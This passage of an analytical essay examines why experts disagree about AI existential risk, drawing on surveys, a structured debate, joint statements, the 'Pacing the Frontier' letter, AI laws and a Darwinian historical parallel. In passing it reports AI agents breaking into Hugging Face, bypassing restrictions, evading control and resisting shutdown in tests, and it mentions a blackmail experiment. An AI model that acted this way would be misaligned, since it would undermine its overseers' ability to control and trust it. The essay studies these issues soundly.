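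The sample has serious limits. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent replied. Only 87 participants reached the last third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

A persuasive speaker can have more effect than a short passage. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 audience members' answers before and after. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

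This suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade, but it doesn't suggest that unfamiliarity had made them sceptical, because before the event people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it afterwards.

People who know the doctrine well disagree too. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over because power would help it, and two explicitly rejected it. When asked what mistakes their movement had made, some named its support for the leading AI companies and others named its calls for a pause. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the range of opinion among experts was probably wider.

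### Agreement about drives, disagreement about danger

Field's survey contains a better clue to the role of ambiguity. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average answers varied with the kind of work they did:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
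| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups nearly agree on the statement about drives, the one closest to instrumental convergence, but disagree widely about the danger. Ambiguity could explain this, because the statement doesn't specify how strong the drives are. An engineer might agree with it while imagining a program that sometimes ignores a stop command, and a safety researcher while imagining a takeover. But the answers about turning AI off suggest another explanation. Two people could expect equally strong drives and disagree about the danger because only one of them trusts the off switch. Field could have distinguished between these explanations by asking separately about the usefulness, pursuit and catastrophe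 claims.

The table also offers some evidence on whether self-interest shapes opinions. People who build AI for a living have a financial reason to think it safe, and they were the most likely to call the risks overstated. But safety researchers have a professional reason to think it dangerous, and people choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe. Self-interest alone also doesn't explain the last row, where industry workers rejected the complaint about safety work more firmly than safety researchers did. With only 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, these differences may be due to chance. A better test would track whether people's opinions change after they change jobs.

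### Eight weeks of structured debate

If opponents mainly misunderstood each other, a long and careful conversation should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried group were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

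The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls with members of the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

During the debate, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent among the worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Even some of this small movement had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

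One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart a typical pair of opponents would be after learning the answer, weighting each possible answer by how likely the participants thought it was. The expected gap fell only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The participants made these forecasts before the shutdown tests of 2025 and the Hugging Face incident, and might answer differently now.

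Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap, because the participants could summarise each other's arguments well. They must also have meant the same thing by catastrophe, because Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

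The two groups started from different observations about how the world works. The sceptics' was that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group's was that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

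Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the study cannot show how far apart experts are in general. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and recommended some of the worried participants. The lack of change in participants' views is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated.

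People can disagree widely about risk and still agree about policy. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. The two groups' actual estimates for such a disaster were close to those figures, at 1 and 32 percent.

### Sorting the points of disagreement

More recent work covers many more people, but they don't answer each other. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, said about AI. Its latest version, from September 2026, covers interviews up to March 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises, including some the guest left unstated, then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for conflicts between their arguments. The models set aside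 any conflict that would disappear if another were resolved, which left the root disagreements.

For existential risk, the average pair's root disagreements divided as follows:

| What the pair disagreed about | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| What will happen | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |
| Definitions | 4% |

The dispute between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AI systems could undo the damage rogue ones do. A better definition of instrumental convergence would not settle either question.

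The figure of 4 percent probably understates the role of ambiguity, because a language model could mistake a verbal disagreement for a causal one. Some guests argued, as LeCun does, that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it. Others argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. As with LeCun and Omohundro, the two sides may not contradict each other, since one denies that AI will have an instinct for power and the other says that power is useful.

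The models treated two conclusions as opposed only if the same person could not hold both. If optimists and pessimists were often talking past each other, many of their conclusions should have been compatible. Only 18 percent were compatible in the debate about existential risk, compared with 74 percent in the debate about AI companions and human relationships, where people disagree about what a genuine relationship is. So most of the podcast's guests seem to have made claims about existential risk that really conflict, although the models may have misread some of them. Two human reviewers approved nearly all of a sample of the reconstructed arguments, but they did not check how the models classified the conflicts.

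Values may also matter more for policy than the table suggests, because the guests were mostly arguing about what AI will do. Koçak and colleagues found that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs but had four root disagreements. Two concerned causes, such as whether the gains would be widely shared, and two concerned values, including whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

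### Dominance, extinction and replacement

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts experts by the future they expect. It calls each outlook a doctrine, which is a broader use of the word than applying it to a single claim such as instrumental convergence.

| Outlook | Will AI overturn the economic and political order? | Can its makers control it? | Likely attitude to AI development |
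|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes, and whoever gets superintelligence first can overpower everyone else | Yes | A race that a country cannot afford to lose |
| Extinction | Yes | No, on the present course | A race to solve alignment before a catastrophe |
| Replacement | No, though it may take over many or even most jobs | Largely, or the question matters less | Ordinary economic competition |

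People who hold the dominance and extinction outlooks largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. According to Amadori and colleagues, they even agree that an unaligned superintelligence would be able to escape human control. They disagree about whether anyone will find a reliable way to control it in time, which is a forecast about research. People who hold the replacement outlook differ from both groups mainly in expecting less radical change. They usually, but not always, expect slower progress too.

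Amadori and colleagues expect governments with different views of AI to come into conflict. A government that fears domination might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI project, and a rival that regards AI as an ordinary technology would see those measures as unprovoked.

The categories do not fit everyone. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three, for his views on export controls, his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent risk of catastrophe, and an essay about AI's benefits. These views can be consistent, since someone can give each of the three futures a substantial probability. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and other people might define the categories differently.

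### One reading, two policies

A calculation with invented figures shows how a single bridging premise can reverse a policy. Suppose Anna and Ben both accept the strong reading and agree on these risks of catastrophe:

- 20 percent if a careful developer leads
- 50 percent if a careless developer leads
- 5 percent if governments agree to a halt and it holds
- 50 percent if they agree to a halt and it fails, because the careful developers stop and a careless one carries on

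If p is the probability that the halt holds, the risk from attempting it is:

0.05p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 − 0.45p

Building first carries a risk of 20 percent if the careful developer is sure to stay ahead. A halt with probability p of holding carries a risk of 0.50 − 0.45p, so the two policies are equally risky when p = 2/3. Anna thinks the halt has an 80 percent chance of holding, which puts its risk at 14 percent, so she supports it. Ben thinks it has a 40 percent chance, which puts its risk at 32 percent, so he wants the careful developer to build first. Clarifying instrumental convergence would not bring them closer, because they disagree about whether the halt would hold.

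Ben's conclusion also depends on the careful developer staying ahead. If he thought the developer had only a 50 percent chance of staying ahead, building first would carry a 35 percent risk, and he would prefer the halt even though he expects it to fail.

Suppose Carol holds a weaker reading and thinks each of the four risks is a tenth as large. The two policies are still equally risky at a confidence of two thirds, so if she shares Anna's confidence in the halt, she also thinks it is the safer policy. But the halt lowers her estimate of the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, from 2 percent to 1.4 percent, while it lowers Anna's by 6 points. If both think a halt must reduce the risk by at least 3 points to justify delaying new medicines and policing research, Anna will support it and Carol will oppose it because they read the doctrine differently.

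### Which disputes would a clearer doctrine settle?

Clearer wording would help most where people have different systems or different degrees of danger in mind. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied that people assume the warnings are only about language models. Another objected that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". These two may not disagree until someone asks them about future agents. Restating the doctrine would also help Anna and Carol see that they disagree about how large the danger is, and they could then look for evidence.

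MIRI and some developers both say that catastrophe is the "default", but they use the word differently. Clearing up that difference would only partly settle their argument, because they would still disagree about whether a special effort to prevent catastrophe will succeed. Amodei and his critics would likewise still disagree about whether more capable systems will keep the scruples they learned in training.

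Even if the doctrines were unambiguous, the disputes over chip exports and over whether to halt, build first or deter rivals would mostly remain, because they depend on forecasts about governments. The dispute over Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk would mostly remain too, because it depends on values. These are the main policy disputes among people who know the arguments well, so ambiguity probably explains only a small part of what divides them.

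More precise wording can also reveal disagreements that vague wording hides. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a lasting fall in well-being to very low levels. The median estimates were 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the sceptics. Members of both groups could therefore say that AI may well end badly for humanity, and seem to be on the same side, even though their estimates of an existential catastrophe this century differed more than a hundredfold.

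## Ambiguous wording in joint statements, laws and company rules

People who want to act together often choose wording that leaves out what they disagree about. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. One person could sign because he expected machines to seize power, and another because she feared terrorists would use a chatbot to design a virus. The statement did not assert the usefulness, pursuit or catastrophe claim and committed nobody to a policy.

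Ambiguous wording lets more people join a coalition, but it can also postpone an argument until it is harder to settle. Four ideas from law, sociology and philosophy help predict what will happen.

### Four ideas about shared wording

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes agreements in which people accept a particular result and fairly narrow reasons for it, without having to agree on any fundamental principle. Two judges might order a landlord to mend a roof, one because she thinks people should keep their contracts and the other because he wants to protect tenants. If Sunstein is right, people with incompatible theories can act together as long as they stick to particulars.

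Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds a second kind of agreement, in which people agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, but not on what it requires. Such formulas help people write constitutions, and courts can then decide what the words mean in each case. No court decides what a public statement about AI requires of its signers.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas hope to unite people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with people who worry about far more advanced systems. Both groups might support limits on military AI, for example. The paper cites the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists continued to agree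 closely on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting these systems.

They also warn that such agreements are brittle, because the parties haven't examined where their agreement ends. A quick deal on one policy might also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. They think the worst case is when the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, because this hides their disagreement without producing a policy. A certification scheme that names the tests a product must pass would avoid this problem.

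A boundary object is something that people from different social worlds can adapt to their own needs while still recognising it as the same thing. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) developed the idea from the early history of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Amateur collectors, hired hands, university administrators and professional zoologists were all interested in the same species and habitats, but for different reasons. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted to study evolution. He didn't need the collectors to share that aim, but he gave them precise rules for collecting and describing specimens. The museum's history suggests that cooperation can last without consensus if a common procedure makes each group's work usable by the others.

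People seem unable to agree on what some words mean. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argues that the proper use of concepts such as art and democracy inevitably involves endless disputes about what that use is. Each of these words praises a complex achievement, and people disagree about which parts of it matter most. He imagines a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which one team specialises in speed and another in direction. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays best. He predicts that such disputes will continue even when everyone argues reasonably and understands how the others use the word.

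Gallie considers the objection that people who disagree over a word might simply be using it for different things. He answers that they are disputing the same concept if they all derived their use of the word from an example they accept as correct. "Safe" partly fits his account, since it praises a complex achievement whose parts people weigh differently. But nobody has built a safe superintelligence that could serve as the example, so some disputes about the word may be plain confusion. "Instrumental convergence" fits much less well, because it isn't a term of praise and its readings are separate claims that people can test one at a time.

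The philosopher Nicholas Shackel gave the most hostile account of ambiguity in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, where he described the motte-and-bailey doctrine. Such a doctrine combines an exciting claim that is hard to defend with a dull one that is easy to defend. Its supporters retreat to the dull claim when critics press them and go back to the exciting one when the critics leave. The name comes from a type of medieval castle where people lived on pleasant land, the bailey, and retreated under attack to a dank tower on a mound, the motte. If Shackel is right, supporters will return to the exciting claim without offering any new argument for it.

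The motte-and-bailey charge would fit someone who defends instrumental convergence by showing that power is useful, then recommends a policy that makes sense only if AI will probably take over. It does not fit Carlsmith, who stated the further premises he needed and gave each a probability. Shackel later explained on the Practical Ethics blog that he was describing a fault in a doctrine, so the charge can apply even if one supporter makes the bold claim and another defends the modest one. This version is harder to apply fairly to a large movement, because its members may simply disagree with each other.

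### From extinction risk to a prohibition

The people who signed the 2023 statement soon supported different policies. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, kept building more capable models. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists on the list, signed a Future of Life Institute statement that none of the three company heads signed. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably".

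Stix and Maas's warning about vague principles fits the 2023 statement well. The statement may still have been useful, because politicians can act on a danger more easily when famous people have publicly called it real. A commenter on a later letter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, wrote that credible public signals give them cover for a much wider range of actions. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that a statement can matter without specifying what anyone should do.

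The October statement was much closer to Sunstein's first kind of agreement. Its supporters ranged from the nationalist Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, a former adviser to Democratic presidents, and they could oppose superintelligence for religious, economic or military reasons, or because they accepted the strong reading. The statement proposed a clear policy without making clear when it should end. One scientist might call superintelligence controllable once a model had passed a year of tests, while another might want decades of success with weaker systems. They can campaign together because nobody has to choose a standard yet. If governments enacted the prohibition, the meaning of "safely and controllably" would become one of the main points of dispute.

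Clear wording doesn't guarantee consistent conduct either. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By July he had announced his own AI company, xAI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

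*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees supplied 533 and OpenAI employees 330. A day later there were 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. One estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of staff who signed at 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google.

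Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the text. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they had not called for a stop or a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) came closest to the wording and said the signatories wanted help with tools to slow development if that ever became necessary.

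Four signatories from OpenAI also explained their support differently, though all could sign because each wanted the tools to exist. Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that having no plan would be negligent. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

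In the published comments, people who wanted a slowdown said so openly when they signed, and people who opposed stopping said that too. The comments therefore give little support to the suspicion of a motte and bailey, in which the signatories want a slowdown but claim under pressure that they want only the option. It is a mistake to count all 1,224 names as votes for slowing down, because that treats an argument for having the option as an argument for using it.

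Soares of MIRI makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the wording hides how alarmed the signatories are. They wrote that society might need time to "address emerging risks". He thinks an ordinary reader will imagine models that sometimes escape from tests, while many signatories are thinking of machines that copy themselves, improve their own intelligence and eventually displace humanity. He also objects to "security measures", because he thinks they would be useless once AI was rapidly improving itself. He wanted the letter to ask for an option to stop before automated research got out of control.

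Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase about emerging risks is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks the ambiguity was the right decision. He would have preferred Soares's sentence, but says that the word "stop" would have lost the statement many signatures. If 1,200 people would sign a request for tools and 300 would sign a request to stop, the longer list would be more useful to a government that wants to justify paying for inspection equipment, but a government would learn much more from the shorter list about how many researchers favour stopping.

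The tools might become a boundary object. Mowshowitz mentions work from MIRI showing that someone with enough information about a model's computation can reproduce its internal activity exactly. An inspector might therefore rerun a small sample of a company's work to check that the company had described it truthfully. Supporters of a halt, supporters of a speed limit and officials who want to catch a rival cheating could all use the same check. They would first have to agree on what companies must record and who may see it, just as Grinnell's collectors had to follow his rules. The letter contained no such rules, though its supporters could reasonably answer that writing them would be part of the effort they asked for.

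### What people did with the word "pace"

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but in different terms. OpenAI said that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves, and wanted society to have time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" against its new abilities. Someone could want that because they worry about hackers using obedient models, even if they don't expect any model to seek power.

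In September, the phrase took on a stronger meaning. The lawmakers who had led work on three state AI laws wrote, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, that coordinated efforts to pace the frontier were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees had asked the government to prepare tools, whereas the lawmakers called on the companies to work together because the companies were rushing ahead of progress on safety. An agreement to release products more slowly might break competition law, which restricts agreements between rival firms. Geoff Penington, one of OpenAI's signatories, had already mentioned this problem.

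Amodei used the phrase again in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- coordination within the industry on the speed of progress
- cooperation between countries

He committed Anthropic only to the first step. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which could refer to all three steps, one of them or just the general sentiment. Of these responses, only Altman's promise gives outsiders something definite to check.

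Both companies could keep their promises without slowing down. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because its own agents had bypassed their restrictions. No agreement with its rivals required the pause. Neither action shows bad faith, since the companies had not promised a particular speed.

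People who support pacing may also disagree about whom to restrain, since the word "pace" covers both slowing everyone and slowing China, which are different policies. Earlier in the summer, several technology companies had signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign it. In the company's response, Amodei repeated his warnings about authoritarian governments and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, but denied wanting to ban open models.

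On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, so he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei clearly signed for some reason other than a shared view of how fast AI should develop. They could agree on auditors because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules without deciding whether AI will seek power. The accord's value will depend on whether those rules are strict and what happens when a company breaks them.

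The United States and China used different names for the dialogue they had agreed to hold. On 25 September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the United States, both sides had accepted the term "Super Intelligence", while China said only that it valued the American use of the term. The two governments can meet under different names, but they would need a shared definition of an incident before the reporting channel could work reliably. If a bank's customer-service program caused a panic, for example, a Chinese official might report it as an AI incident, while an American official might think it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

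### How laws and company rules fix a meaning

Legal texts are much more specific than open letters because a company that must report a danger has to know what counts as one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet some of their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53, which became law that September, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Google DeepMind added two levels of "instrumental reasoning" to its company policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in February 2025.

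| Text | Operative words | Claim it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The pursuit claim, as a possibility that companies must assess |
| SB 53 | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | None, because the behaviour counts whatever caused it |
| Frontier Safety Framework | "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | None as a prediction, but the pursuit claim as a possibility |

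The EU's code comes closest to the theory. It lists possible sources of loss of control, including power-seeking, deception and resistance to having one's goals changed. The last is very close to Bostrom's goal-content integrity. But a company can assess whether its model seeks power without believing that most intelligent agents would. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

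California's lawmakers avoided the theory almost entirely. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or evading control. The definition applies whether a model escaped because of a programming error or planned its escape. The threshold is also far below the disaster described in the catastrophe claim, so a California official and a researcher at MIRI could both speak of "catastrophic risk" while imagining disasters that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred million.

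SB 53 requires companies to report a "loss of control" that causes death or injury, but doesn't define the phrase. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception would probably cover Anthropic's blackmail experiment, because the researchers built the scenario to see whether the model would do such things. The Hugging Face incident would be a harder case, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an escape from the test.

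New York's RAISE Act began with broader language. Under the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, a reportable incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. An agent that deleted a file without permission would meet the first condition, so whether the incident was reportable would depend mostly on the evidence of risk. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments modelled on California's law, and the act takes effect in January 2027. The lawmakers behind the September letter therefore publicly asked companies for much more than these two laws require. A statute that limited the speed of development would have to define how fast is too fast, which a legislator can leave open when calling for pacing.

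Google DeepMind uses the language of instrumental convergence, but it defines its levels by a model's abilities and doesn't require evidence that the model has any goals. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second when the company can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

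This is a sensible way to write a rule while the pursuit claim is unsettled, because researchers can measure stealth more easily than motives. A sceptic such as Thorstad could accept the levels as a precaution without changing his mind about power-seeking. Applying the levels still requires judgement, since two teams could disagree about what they could rule out from the same results.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

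Changing a word can also narrow what an institution does. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

People worried about unfair algorithms and people worried about extinction had united under the word "safety". The new name left out much of what concerned the first group, but the institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund for alignment research. A researcher who accepts the strong reading could do much the same work there as before. "Security" also suits officials who mainly fear hostile states, because it covers both an obedient model used by a foreign spy and a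 model that evades its operators. The name does not establish which of these the institute should prioritize if it cannot test for both.

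## Three earlier doctrines with ambiguous cores: natural selection, containment, precaution

Ambiguous doctrines are much older than AI. People cited each of Charles Darwin's "struggle for existence", the American diplomat George Kennan's "counter-force" and the precautionary principle of environmental law to support opposed policies. Historians and philosophers have studied these disputes closely enough to show, at least roughly, whether the opponents read the words differently or agreed on their meaning but differed over bridging premises.

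### Natural selection and the "struggle for existence"

Darwin argued in 1859 that species change because plants and animals produce far more young than can survive. Individuals vary slightly, and those with helpful variations tend to leave more offspring, which inherit the same advantages. He called this process natural selection and the pressure behind it the struggle for existence.

The pressure comes from how fast organisms multiply. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin cites the botanist Linnaeus's calculation that if an annual plant produced only two seeds, each seedling produced two more the next year, and so on, there would be a million plants after twenty years. Plants don't multiply like this, so most seeds and seedlings must die. Darwin cleared a patch of ground three feet by two and marked the weeds as they came up. Of 357 seedlings, 295 died, mostly because slugs and insects ate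 them.

Darwin wrote that he used the term "struggle for existence" "in a large and metaphorical sense", which covered one creature's dependence on another as well as success in leaving offspring, so a struggle need not involve a fight. In his examples, two dogs struggle over food in a famine, a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, and mistletoe struggles with other fruiting plants to tempt the birds that spread its seeds. Darwin thought it more accurate to say that the desert plant depends on moisture. He admitted that these senses "pass into each other" and that he used a single term for convenience. Darwin Online, which compares the editions of the book, shows that he added a subheading about the "large sense" in 1866 and dropped it from the next edition.

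Readers could therefore take the struggle to be mainly between members of the same species, between groups, or between living things and their surroundings. The biologist Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, took the first view and in 1888 compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, replied in articles that became the book *Mutual Aid* (1902). He had seen animals in Siberia struggle with snow and cold far more than with their own kind, and he thought those that helped each other survived best. To support his view, he quoted Darwin's remark about the metaphorical sense.

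Huxley and Kropotkin read the phrase "struggle for existence" differently. Huxley had in mind something like Darwin's dogs fighting over food, and Kropotkin something like his desert plant surviving drought. They also disagreed about a fact, how often animals of the same species compete. The historian Daniel Todes has found that many Russian naturalists shared Kropotkin's doubts about overcrowding. They worked in a vast, cold and thinly populated country, whereas Darwin had drawn on the English economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote about people multiplying faster than their food.

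Kropotkin wanted people to cooperate freely without a state. Huxley saw nature as harsher than Kropotkin did, but he argued in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that moral progress depends on resisting the natural process instead of imitating it.

The philosopher Herbert Spencer also thought the struggle was harsh, but he wanted the government to leave it alone. In a passage quoted by Ruse (2017) in *Evolutionary Biology and Beliefs*, he attacked supporters of the Poor Law, which gave public relief to the destitute, arguing that relief encouraged "the reckless and incompetent" to multiply. Spencer and Huxley could agree about how nature works and still disagree about policy, because only Spencer treated the natural process as a guide to what people should do.

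Spencer published his view of the Poor Law in 1851, eight years before *The Origin of Species*, so he could not have got it from Darwin. His view of evolution was also less brutal than this passage suggests. He thought hardship spurred creatures to greater effort and that their offspring inherited the improvements. He also expected conflict to give way to cooperation as societies advanced. Ruse therefore regards the free libraries funded by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie as very much in Spencer's spirit, even though Carnegie had broken a strike at his own steelworks.

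Ruse compares Spencer with Darwin and with Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently. Darwin, a rich man, defended inherited wealth because it paid for the arts. In 1872 he complained that trade unions wanted good and bad workmen to work the same hours for the same wages. He thought cooperative societies, like unions, excluded competition, and he called this exclusion "a great evil". Yet he argued that a tribe whose members were more moral would have an immense advantage over its rivals. Wallace thought the struggle was always between groups, so a trait that harmed individuals could spread if it helped their group. He wanted local authorities to organise production for the benefit of the workers.

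Ruse concludes that the three men's social beliefs led them to draw different social conclusions from their science. Three cases cannot prove this, but the date of Spencer's attack on the Poor Law supports it. So does Wallace's life, though it does not fit Ruse's statement that Wallace was "ever a socialist". Wallace admired the reformer Robert Owen as a boy, but he later recalled that he had long considered socialism impracticable, and he named his first son after Spencer. Reading Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* in 1889 changed his mind. He had believed in natural selection for more than thirty years by then, so the theory alone cannot explain why he became a socialist.

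The theory's political meaning also varied from place to place. The geographer David Livingstone describes people using it to attack collectivism in one place and to justify colonial rule in another. Elsewhere, people saw it as a threat to racial segregation. A colonist and a segregationist might both think of nature as a fight, but they had different institutions to defend, so a difference over the word "struggle" could hardly account for all this.

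Darwin objected only mildly to the political uses of his theory and never campaigned publicly against them. In 1860 he joked in a letter that a Manchester newspaper had shown he had proved "might is right", so that Napoleon was right and so was every cheating tradesman. In 1879 he called it a foolish idea to connect socialism with natural selection, as some Germans did. He also made his theory easier to misread in one way by adopting Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" as an alternative to "natural selection". Wallace had persuaded him to do so because he worried that "natural selection" made readers imagine somebody doing the selecting. The new phrase avoided that, but "fittest" can easily suggest the strongest or the most deserving.

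Biologists eventually settled the scientific meaning by replacing the metaphor with something they could count. In the 1920s and 1930s, R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and others described selection in terms of how many offspring different types leave. In the simplest case, where offspring take after a single parent:

p′ = p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂)

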